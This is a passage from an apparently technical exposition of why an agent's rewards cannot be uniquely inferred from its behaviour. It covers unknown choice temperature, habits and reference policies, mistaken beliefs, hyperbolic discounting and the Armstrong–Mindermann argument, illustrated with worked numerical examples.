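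Ordinary reward learning can produce this mistake. In a standard method, a person compares pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm infers rewards that explain the choices. The algorithm assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count what they expect to follow from the clip's final state. They show that if each comparison involves two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. This happens because the algorithm does not account for people's expectations and so treats them as reward. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal if ε is small and M is more than slightly above 1.

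In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study of learned rewards in Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also cite a 1998 experiment in which designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its goal. The cyclist learned to circle the goal, repeatedly collecting the reward for approaching it.

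These cases show that the mistake happens, but not how common it is. The theorem about mixtures covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real settings. They expect problems when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in states that are valuable only as steps towards them.

Some reward functions that reflect long-run value are harmless. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures how far the action falls short of the best one. Bradley Knox and others, cited by Marklund and colleagues, noted in 2024 that using the exact advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies. This is potential shaping again, with Φ = V. In the corridor, it changes the docking reward to 0 for moving, −0.09 for staying in the far cell and −0.1 for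 staying in the near one. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents given approximate advantages as rewards did poorly in a set of test environments.

### Separating present from future reward

An observer can often separate immediate rewards from future ones by comparing two agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or dynamics. Each agent's policy is consistent with a family of reward functions, which differ by shaping terms calculated with that agent's discount factor and dynamics. The true reward function must belong to both families, and the functions in both often differ only by a constant.

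Cao and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let γ₁ and E₁ be the discount factor and the average over next states for the first agent, and γ₂ and E₂ those for the second. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or u is constant. If so, the two policies determine the shared reward function up to a constant, or else no shared function exists. In the second case, the observer learns that something in the model is wrong.

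Any two different discount factors are enough in the two-room example. The log-odds of moving from A are log 3 + (γ − 0.5) × (v(B) − v(A)). If the agent moves 87% of the time at a discount factor of 0.9, its log-odds are 1.90, compared with 1.10 at 0.5. So v(B) − v(A) must be 2, which rules out the first and third columns of the table. Cao and colleagues show that changing the discount factor is also always enough in the one-variable linear-quadratic control problems they study, which resemble Kalman's.

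If the two conditions are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated rewards. At a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.9, the same agent would move 75.4% of the time instead of 75%. The observer would need tens of thousands of choices to detect the difference.

Discount factors are hard to change in practice, but an observer could jam the door out of A. Staying and moving would then both leave the agent in A, and only the immediate rewards would distinguish the two actions. The three agents would choose to move 75%, 52% and 90% of the time, as they would in A with a discount factor of 0.

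This works only if jamming the door doesn't change the rewards. The third agent's 2.20 might be a reward for trying the door or for arriving in B. If it is for arriving in B, jamming the door removes it, and the forecast of 90% is wrong. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning a reward to each state and action and assuming that it is the same in both environments.

Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state as well, which makes changes in the dynamics much harder to deal with. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. Rewards of 3 for reaching B and 1 for reaching C have an average of 2, and so do rewards of 100 and −96, so the agent's choices can't distinguish them. If B becomes more likely, at 60%, the averages become 2.2 and 21.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, the old behaviour places no limit at all on the expected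 reward in the new environment. If they change for every state and action, any policy could turn out to be optimal. (Part of this freedom comes from rewards for transitions that were impossible before.)

A deadline can also help an observer infer the agent's rewards, if those rewards stay the same from step to step. On the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and any known final payoff. One step earlier, they also depend on the rewards available on the last step, and so on. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this sequence of policies determines the reward function up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and that the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away. For the agent that starts in A, two steps are enough. However, the observer needs many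 separate episodes, and the original ambiguity returns if rewards can change over time.

Another approach is to give an agent a series of tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that the agent has the same private rewards in every task, and that each task adds rewards known to the observer. For example, a driver might privately value courtesy towards pedestrians while the task is to park. They also assume that the private rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. Two private reward functions then lead to the same behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. In Amin and Singh's earlier work, the scale of the rewards was also undetermined. Here, the known task rewards fix the scale.

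An observer who can choose the tasks can find the private rewards quickly. In each task, the person starts in some state and can either stay there forever or move permanently to a reference state, whose reward is set at zero. Each option gives the same reward at every step, so the option with the higher long-run value also has the higher immediate reward. The observer adds a known bonus to the starting state and sees whether the person stays. If they do, their private reward plus the bonus is at least zero. The observer can adjust the bonus to halve the range of possible rewards with every task, as with the gambles between foods, and can test every state at the same time.

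There is no such guarantee if the observer can't choose the tasks. If the same task comes up every day, the observer learns nothing new after the first demonstration, though copying that demonstration is enough to do the task. Amin and colleagues build an algorithm for this setting that acts on the person's behalf and receives a demonstration only when it does noticeably worse than the person would have. With d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the tasks.

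## Unknown randomness in choice

The results for softmax agents in the previous section assumed that the observer knew the temperature. Usually the observer doesn't, and choices alone can't reveal it.

Suppose the snack agent follows the softmax rule instead of always taking the apple, so the probability P(a) that it takes food a is proportional to exp(score(a)/T), where T is the temperature. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of a over b:

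log[P(a)/P(b)] = [score(a) − score(b)] / T

With enough data, an observer can estimate the left side as precisely as they like. The right side contains two unknowns, a difference in scores and a temperature, and the data determine only their ratio.

For example, suppose that with only a biscuit and a carrot on the table, the agent takes the biscuit 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2. An agent with scores of (3, 2, 0) for the apple, biscuit and carrot and a temperature of 1 fits this record, because the difference of 2 divided by 1 is 2. An agent with scores of (15, 10, 0) and a temperature of 5 fits equally well, because its difference of 10 divided by 5 is also 2. The two agents also behave identically when the apple is available, taking it 70.5% of the time. So we can't infer from the 88% how strongly the agent prefers biscuits. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed,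 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

The same ambiguity arises when decisions have later consequences. Doubling all the rewards and the temperature doubles every Q-value, including the contribution from the entropy bonus, so the policy stays the same. In the two-room example, an agent that earns 2.20 for each trip to B at a temperature of 1 behaves like one that earns 4.39 at a temperature of 2, if the penalty for the trip back doubles too. Changing the discount factor or jamming the door doesn't distinguish the two agents, because the second agent's Q-values are twice the first's in every environment. An unknown temperature therefore adds one free parameter to those left by potential shaping.

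If the temperature is the same in all the agent's choices, its behaviour still reveals the order of the scores and the ratios between their differences. Whatever the temperature, the gap between the biscuit's score and the carrot's is twice the gap between the apple's and the biscuit's. This rules out scores of (27, 8, 0), which a full ranking of the foods would allow. The ratios can be inferred because the agent sometimes chooses worse options, and how often it chooses them depends on how much worse they are.

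### Choosing a unit

Economists who model choices fix a unit because, in their models, multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number changes no choice. As SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains, the estimated coefficients therefore measure the effect of each observed variable relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. The standard logit model, which gives softmax choice, sets the variance of the noise to π²/6, or about 1.6. Its coefficients are √1.6 times as large as they would be with a variance of 1.

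Suppose a model of commuters in one city gives a coefficient of −0.05 for each minute of travel and −0.2 for each dollar of cost. In another city, both coefficients are twice as large. Commuters there might care twice as much about time and money, or they might care the same amount while other influences on their choices, such as the weather, vary half as much. In both cities, travel time is worth 25 cents a minute, or $15 an hour, because the scale of the coefficients cancels when we divide one by the other. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists scale normalisation among the conditions for interpreting utilities and values of time in such models.

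Machine learning researchers use similar conventions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets the scale of the noise to 1 and absorbs it into the reward, so its rewards are in units of the temperature. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the size of the scores. It models a person's preferences as a weighted mix of several rewards, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the choices give weight-to-temperature quotients of 1.5 and 0.5, the temperature must be 0.5 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. This works only if the options differ in enough ways to reveal each quotient. It also makes everyone's total concern equal by definition, so a person who cares twice as much about everything appears half as noisy.

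### Assuming the wrong temperature

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature may still learn a useful reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that for softmax agents, with or without an entropy bonus, this error only rescales the inferred reward, apart from changes such as potential shaping that are harmless in the same environment. The inferred reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They also prove that this guarantee holds for no other error in the softmax model.

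The experiments by Virk and colleagues fit this result. They simulated games in which the true temperature was 2 and the vector of reward parameters had a length of 1. A method that assumed a temperature of 4 had an average error of 1.04, and one that assumed 1 had an error of 0.50. These are almost exactly the errors expected from doubling and halving a vector of length 1. Their own method, which estimates the temperature, had an error of 0.12, but they gave it the length of the vector. When they gave it wrong lengths, from 0.1 to 10 times the true one, it still recovered the relative importance of the parameters accurately.

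With limited data, assuming the wrong temperature can distort the strength of the evidence as well as the units. Suppose an observer thinks that the agent prefers either the biscuit or the carrot by 2, but doesn't know which, and then sees it take the carrot once. At a temperature of 1, this choice favours a preference for the carrot by about 7 to 1. An observer who assumes a temperature of 0.5 would put the odds at about 55 to 1, even though an agent with a temperature of 1 that prefers the biscuit takes the carrot 12% of the time. An observer who overestimates an agent's rationality therefore treats its mistakes as stronger evidence of a preference than they are.

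*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating rationality worsened inferences from short-sighted demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues report that most current Bayesian methods require designers to set the rationality coefficient in advance. They tested mismatched settings on simulated experts whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal. The setting explained more of the variation in results as the number of demonstrations grew, so more data doesn't necessarily make up for a bad assumption about rationality.

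### When temperature varies between decisions

So far the agent has had one temperature for all its choices, but people find some decisions harder than others. Suppose a courier takes tea rather than coffee on 88% of mornings. Each week she also chooses between two kinds of delivery contract, and takes the first 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 for the drinks and 0.5 for the contracts. If her temperature is the same for both, the choice of drink matters about four times as much to her as the choice of contract.

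But the contracts may be long and hard to compare. If her temperature is 1 for drinks and 20 for contracts, the difference between the drinks is 2 and the difference between the contracts is 10, so the contracts matter five times as much. The two percentages fit both explanations equally well. Her choices still show which option she prefers within each decision, and if there were a third kind of contract, they would also show the ratios between the differences among the contracts, but they no longer show how the differences in one decision compare with those in another.

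This can reverse the order of an agent's policies. Under the explanation with a single temperature, the courier would rather always get her preferred drink and the wrong contract than the right contract and the wrong drink, while with two temperatures her preference is reversed. Under both explanations, getting both right is best. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If an agent follows any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability, an observer who assumes ordinary softmax choice over Q-values still identifies the best policies but may rank the others wrongly.

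Some models allow the temperature to vary. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes nested recursive logit, a model of route choice in which each road link can have its own scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work that lets the rationality coefficient depend on the question and on the person answering it. These models are more realistic, but they require further assumptions about how the temperature varies or about the rewards.

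Temperature can also vary between individuals. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, grouped 140 recorded journeys by 79 migrating white storks according to both reward and temperature. A standard statistical criterion favoured four reward functions and three temperatures. They prove that sufficiently long journeys can determine both reward and temperature if all the reward functions are on the same scale and certain other conditions hold. Without a common scale, a stork that appears to have a low temperature could equally well have stronger preferences and the same temperature as the others. Storks with higher fitted temperatures tended to be further ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be because leading birds explore for rising air, in which case the model treats some purposeful behaviour as random.

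### Agents that almost never make mistakes

As the temperature falls, an agent's lapses become too rare to measure. An agent that prefers the biscuit to the carrot by 2 takes the carrot 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 1.8% at 0.5 and 0.005% at 0.2. At 0.1, it does so about twice in a billion choices.

If an observer sees an agent choose the biscuit 10,000 times and never the carrot, they can be fairly confident that the true rate of carrot choices is below 0.03%. The log-odds are then at least about 8, so the difference in value between the biscuit and the carrot is at least about eight times the temperature, with no upper limit. The observer also can't compare the strength of this preference with that of another the agent satisfies just as reliably, because two differences of at least that size could have almost any ratio.

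In the limit, the agent follows the argmax rule and chooses randomly between options that tie. The observer then learns less about the agent's reward. Skalse and Abate show that, in a given environment, all the rewards that fit a softmax policy rank policies in the same way, but the rewards that fit optimal behaviour generally do not, except in trivial environments with one state and two actions.

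### Other kinds of noise

The softmax rule assumes a particular relationship between scores and choice rates, and another noise distribution would give different scores for the same behaviour. The table below compares three assumptions. In each row, the unit is the difference in scores that produces a choice rate of 62%.

| Noise in the difference between two scores | 62% | 88% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
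| Logistic (softmax) | 1 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Normal | 1 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Uniform | 1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The logistic and normal distributions give nearly the same choice probabilities for moderate preferences but diverge for strong ones, where people rarely choose the worse option and the shape of the distribution's tail matters most. Another simple model, which the survey of human feedback also mentions, assumes that people have a fixed probability of error in every comparison. Under that model, a choice rate of 88% means only that people make mistakes 12% of the time, regardless of how strong their preference is.

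Noise can even hide the order of the scores. Suppose an agent scores a carrot at 0 and a biscuit at 1, but noise lowers the biscuit's score by 2 with 60% probability and raises it by 3 with 40% probability. The noise averages zero, yet the agent takes the carrot 60% of the time. An observer who assumed softmax choice would conclude that the agent preferred carrots.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general problem that noisy choices don't reveal preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so their response times provide extra information about their preferences. They show that if the response times satisfy a simple condition, an observer can infer which option a person prefers without knowing how the noise is distributed.

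### Habit and value

An agent may also have a built-in tendency to take some actions more often than others, whatever they lead to. A reference policy represents this tendency by giving each action a probability before its value counts. The agent then takes each action with probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(Q/T)

This is still a softmax rule, but its scores are now

F(s, a) = Q(s, a) + T × log(reference probability of a in s)

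and the log-odds of one action over another are the difference in Q divided by T, plus the log-odds under the reference policy. The same behaviour can therefore come from value, from habit or from a mixture of the two. The table gives three explanations for an agent that takes the biscuit 88% of the time at a temperature of 1.

| Reference probability of the biscuit | Q(biscuit) − Q(carrot) | Rate of biscuits if T doubles |
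|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 73% |
| 88% | 0 | 88% |
| 98% | −2 | 95% |

The first agent prefers biscuits and has no habit. The second doesn't care which food it gets. The third would rather have carrots, but its habit of taking biscuits outweighs that preference. We can say only that F is 2 higher for the biscuit. If the temperature doubled and the habits stayed the same, value would contribute half as much and the three agents would behave differently from one another.

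Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, which serves as the reference policy. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) study language model agents trained this way. A harness consists of the prompts, tools and control logic that present a task to the model and carry out its outputs. Each harness defines its own decision problem, with its own rewards, dynamics and reference policy.

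Mu and colleagues prove that two harnesses have the same optimal policy in the states they share if and only if their F-scores differ only by a constant in each state. If a model is optimal for the harness it was trained with, multiplying its log-odds by T gives the exact differences in F, but not how much of each difference comes from Q. For example, one of their harnesses lets a web agent click twice in one step. An optimal agent might favour this option because it leads to better results, or because the reference policy already favoured it.

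They also prove that this ambiguity is as wide as it could be. Take any F-scores, any reference policy that gives every action some probability, and any dynamics. We can then set

V(s) = T log Σ exp(F(s, a)/T)

Q(s, a) = F(s, a) − T log(reference probability of a in s)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

Adding the habit back to this Q gives the original F, and V is again the only solution to the equation for optimal values, so the policy is unchanged. Some reward function can therefore reproduce the agent's behaviour whatever habits and environment we assume.

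Knowing the reference policy removes this part of the ambiguity. If a model takes the double click 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the log-odds of that choice rise from 0.41 to 2.20, so the difference in Q is 1.79 times T. This calculation assumes training has reached the optimum, which real training only approaches. In experiments by Mu and colleagues on simple web tasks, training reduced the error in a small model's scores by 69% to 90%.

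An observer cannot examine an earlier version of a person or an animal. Moving the foods around, as in the preference assessments, could reveal a habit of reaching to the left but not a habit of taking biscuits.

### A language model's sampling temperature

Language models also have a sampling temperature, which is a different quantity and is known exactly because the user can choose it. The model produces a number called a logit for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The sampling software divides the logits by this temperature and applies the softmax rule.

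Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and says yes rather than no 88% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1. The logit for yes is then 2 higher than the logit for no. At a temperature of 0.5 the model would say yes 98% of the time, and at zero it would always say yes. Lowering the temperature doesn't strengthen the model's preference for yes.

Knowing the sampling temperature lets us recover the logits, but logits have no fixed unit of value. In the theory used by Mu and colleagues, T is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy during training. If the model is optimal for that training, its logit differences equal differences in F divided by T. A logit difference of 2 then corresponds to a difference in F of 0.2 if T was 0.1, and of 0.02 if T was 0.01. The developer may know T, but an outsider who sees only the answers does not. If the model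 was not trained on rewards, there is no such T, and treating its logits as values is a further assumption.

### Measuring the scale

To separate scores from temperature, an observer needs something whose value to the agent is already known. The survey of human feedback calls this a calibration reward function and notes that the rationality coefficient can't be identified without one.

Suppose we know that a coin adds 1 to the score of whatever food comes with it, and we put one beside the carrot. The agent with scores of (3, 2, 0) and a temperature of 1 takes the biscuit 73% of the time instead of 88%. The agent with scores of (15, 10, 0) and a temperature of 5 still takes it 86% of the time, because one point is small compared with the differences between its scores.

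If we don't know what a coin is worth to the agent, the same test gives its preferences in coins. An agent that drops to 73% might value the coin at 1 and have a temperature of 1, or value it at 5 and have a temperature of 5. In both cases, it would give up two coins to have a biscuit instead of a carrot. This is enough to predict how the agent will trade food against money, but not to tell whether it cares more about either than another agent does.

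We can also use coins to find out whether the courier cares more about drinks or contracts. We add coins to the less popular option until she chooses each option half the time. The two scores are then equal, whatever the temperature. If it takes two coins to make coffee as popular as tea, and ten to make the second contract as popular as the first, she cares five times as much about which contract she gets as about which drink. The gambles that Amin and Singh use to compare outcomes could work in the same way for a noisy agent, if we looked for the point where she chooses each option half the time instead of the point where a perfect chooser switches. Both tests assume that a coin or a gamble is worth the same in each decision, that the noise favours neither option, and that the agent has no habit of choosing one over the other.

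## Unknown decision rules and beliefs

So far, the observer has known roughly how an agent turns its values into actions, for example by the argmax or softmax rule. But people also forget things, plan only a few steps ahead, give in to temptation and hold false beliefs. An observer who knows neither an agent's values nor how well it pursues them has to infer both from the same behaviour.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the link between values and behaviour a planner, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of an agent's skill, biases and mistaken beliefs. For a softmax agent, the temperature is one of the planner's parameters. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy for that reward function.

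The robot in the corridor moves in both cells. Very different pairs are compatible with this policy.

| Planner | Reward for docking | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 | Moves in both cells |
| Minimises total reward | −1 | Moves in both cells |
| Moves in both cells whatever the reward | Any number | Moves in both cells |

The second robot is as skilful as the first but works against its own reward function. Every planner p has an opposite like this, −p, which treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. Then −p with −R returns the same policy as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel.

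Adding a trapdoor distinguished the docking reward from the step cost, but it can't distinguish these robots, because the maximiser and the minimiser behave identically in every environment and the planner that ignores reward can also have a rule for trapdoors. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, about the planner, to Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds. Unlike experimental ambiguity, ambiguity about the planner can remain no matter how many environments the observer tries.

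### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy for every reward function.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the environment and the agent's action in every state, so further observation could add nothing. Its only assumption that makes the observer's task harder is that any function from rewards to policies counts as a possible planner. The proof doesn't apply if the observer excludes planners that ignore reward or work against it. However, the agent's behaviour can't justify excluding them, because they predict it perfectly.

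Uncertainty about an agent's values matters to anyone who wants to help it. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best total reward available and the total that the policy can expect to earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible. Suppose a helper must open one of two boxes for someone. One box is worth 1 to that person and the other −1, but the helper has no idea which is which. Choosing a box outright risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of 1, which is the lowest that any policy can guarantee.

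The robot's behaviour limits what its reward could be only if we assume something about its planner. If the robot maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.9 and understands the corridor, its reward must be one under which moving is best, such as the docking reward or the step cost. If it instead minimises discounted reward, its reward must be the negative of one of those.

### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

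A planner that sabotages its own goals seems contrived. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor, and one might expect it to eliminate the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has five steps:

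1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. This takes only a short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short programs can also turn the policy into compatible pairs. One pair combines a planner that always returns the policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both signs in this second pair gives a third.
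3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing both signs in the true pair also takes only a short program. A person's true reward function and its exact opposite therefore belong to pairs of similar complexity.
5. The true pair is much more complex than the policy, so a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

The first four steps depend on an assumption about the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a program one character long and every other pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions in steps 2 and 4 add at most a small constant to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, since loops and minus signs are short.

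Even a small constant can matter, though. In the standard way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. Step 4 therefore shows that any difference in probability between a person's values and their opposite depends on features of the language, such as whether "maximise" is shorter to write than "minimise", and not on anything the person did. It doesn't prove that the two are about equally probable.

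Step 5 is a conjecture, and it is false for some agents. The shortest description of a perfect chess player's policy may well be "search for the move that gives the best chance of winning", which already consists of a planner and a reward function. If so, the true pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann first point out how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair of planner and reward would have to specify how much of each price came from the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. So they think any division into planner and reward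 involves many choices that the policy doesn't determine. They also cite the long, unsuccessful search for a simple way to make this division, which they call indicative but not a proof.

I find none of this decisive would be one way for a critic to respond, and the disagreement argument is the easiest to resist.

People disagree about hard arithmetic problems even though the problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so disagreement about how to separate bias from preference doesn't show that information is missing. There may be a short rule for separating them that nobody has found. Or there may be no single correct division, in which case there is no true pair that Occam's razor fails to identify.

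Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't exclude a planner that returns the policy, because it runs as fast as the policy does. Preferring simple reward functions favours the reward of zero everywhere, and preferring simple planners favours the one that looks only at immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still meet that requirement by dividing the states into two groups, ignoring reward in one and rewarding whatever the policy does in the other.

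### Beliefs that trade off against values

An observer who knows that an agent maximises expected value can still confuse the agent's beliefs with its values. Suppose two donors support a research project that might prevent a catastrophe. The first gives the project a 10% chance of success and values success at 10 billion lives. The second gives it only a 0.001% chance but values success at 100 trillion lives, because she also counts future generations. Both assign the project an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they make the same choice between it and any other charity whose value they agree on.

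Changes in behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. Both donors might once have put the chance at 0.001% and the stakes at 10 billion lives, which makes the project worth only 100,000 lives. The first then changed her mind about the facts and the second about morality, but their donations changed identically.

The trade-off is general. An agent that maximises expected utility scores an action a by adding up p(s) × u(a, s) over the possible circumstances s, where p is a probability and u is a utility. Take any other probabilities q that are positive in the same circumstances, and let

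u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s)/q(s)

Then q × u′ equals p × u in every circumstance, so every action has the same score as before. For the donors, the probability of success falls by a factor of 10,000 and the value of success rises by the same factor.

This substitution works because u′ can vary with the circumstances in any way. If we restrict how values can vary, behaviour can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an investor bets on a share price rising only if her possible gain is more than twice her possible loss. She may think a rise is 50% likely and mind losses twice as much as she enjoys gains. Or she may weigh gains and losses equally and think a rise is only one-third likely. Further bets on a rise can't distinguish these explanations, but bets against a rise can. In the first case she still requires a gain of more than twice the loss, while in the second she accepts any gain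 of more than half the loss. This test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the share rises or not, which may be false if her job depends on the company.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the shared cards she has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is 1 of the 990 hands he could have, given the cards Alice can see. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or she can fold and let him win. She may want money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money.

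| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Alice wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations, but we still don't know what she wants or what she thinks Bob has. We would learn more by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. If she then calls with the better hand, she wants the money, at least in that game.

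When decisions have later consequences, the formula for a softmax agent's rewards includes an average over next states, weighted by the agent's own beliefs about where each action leads. One agent in the two-room example had values of 0 for A and 2 for B, and a reward of −1.29 for moving from A. If it wrongly believed that the door out of A stuck half the time, a reward of −0.79 would produce the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that a policy contains fewer numbers than the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that produce it. In the two-room example, the policy has two numbers, but there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where actions lead and the discount factor.

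### Preferences that reverse over time

The agents in earlier sections discounted exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people and other animals better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership and k = 1. Buying the membership has a reward of −1. The buyer can then exercise, for a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30. She can go home instead of buying or exercising, for a reward of 0.

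Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Her preference has reversed even though her rewards are the same. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of planner, who respond differently to this reversal. A resolute person sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person doesn't foresee the reversal, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees it, so she doesn't buy the membership.

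An observer who sees someone buy a gym membership and never use it might conclude that she is naive and wanted to exercise. But she might discount exponentially with γ = 0.5, have the same rewards for exercise and its benefits, and get a reward of 1 from buying the membership. The gym could find out by offering a slightly cheaper membership that obliges her to exercise. The naive person would take it because she expects to exercise anyway, while the exponential discounter would prefer the ordinary membership because she never intended to exercise.

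If the observer knows the discount function, the environment and the kind of planner, the policy determines the rewards up to a modified form of potential shaping, which shifts all of the planner's Q-values in a state by the same amount. Skalse and Abate prove this for softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated planners, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. They don't have an exact result for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

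Even this much knowledge may not be enough to help someone plan more patiently. Suppose a person with k = 1 is deciding whether to buy a ticket today for a concert tomorrow. If buying the ticket has a reward of −4 and the concert has a reward of 6, going is worth −4 + 6/2 = −1. If she enjoys buying tickets but dislikes concerts, with rewards of 1 and −4, going is also worth 1 − 4/2 = −1. Her choices are the same in both cases. An assistant that planned for her with γ = 0.9 would value going at 1.4 in the first case and −2.6 in the second, so it would need information about which case applied.

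Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises for every reward function if the agent's choices affect the next state somewhere in the environment, and if the observed agent and the new planner give different weights to a reward one step away. Some other reward function then always produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the new discounting. If the two discount functions differ only at longer delays, the problem still arises in some environments.

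### Small errors in the assumed planner

Nobody knows a person's planner exactly, so a real observer has to approximate it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. An error in the temperature of a softmax agent is unusually harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward.

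A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent will pay up to 100 for a machine that gives it the same reward at every step, starting immediately. A constant reward of r is worth r/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the reward is 1 per step. An observer who assumes 0.98 infers a reward of 2 per step, so an error of about 1% in the discount factor doubles the estimate.

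Rare mistakes can also distort the results. Suppose an agent follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, but 1% of the time its hand slips and it takes the worse of two options. An observer who knows the temperature but not about the slips would make these inferences:

| True difference in score | How often the agent takes the worse option | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
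| 5 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 27.6% | 1.0 |

The strongest preference is twice as strong as the second but appears only slightly stronger. If the agent had to choose between satisfying the strongest preference and the other two, it would choose the strongest, because 10 is more than 6. The observer would predict the opposite, because 4.6 is less than 5.1.

Better models reduce these errors. In their broader analysis of misspecification, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who tested planners based on many findings from behavioural psychology. Wrong planners sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner became more accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the planner: adding known features of human behaviour by hand, and learning the planner from data. Armstrong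 and Mindermann's argument applies to the second way if the observer tries to learn the planner and the rewards together from behaviour alone.

### Assumptions that make values recoverable

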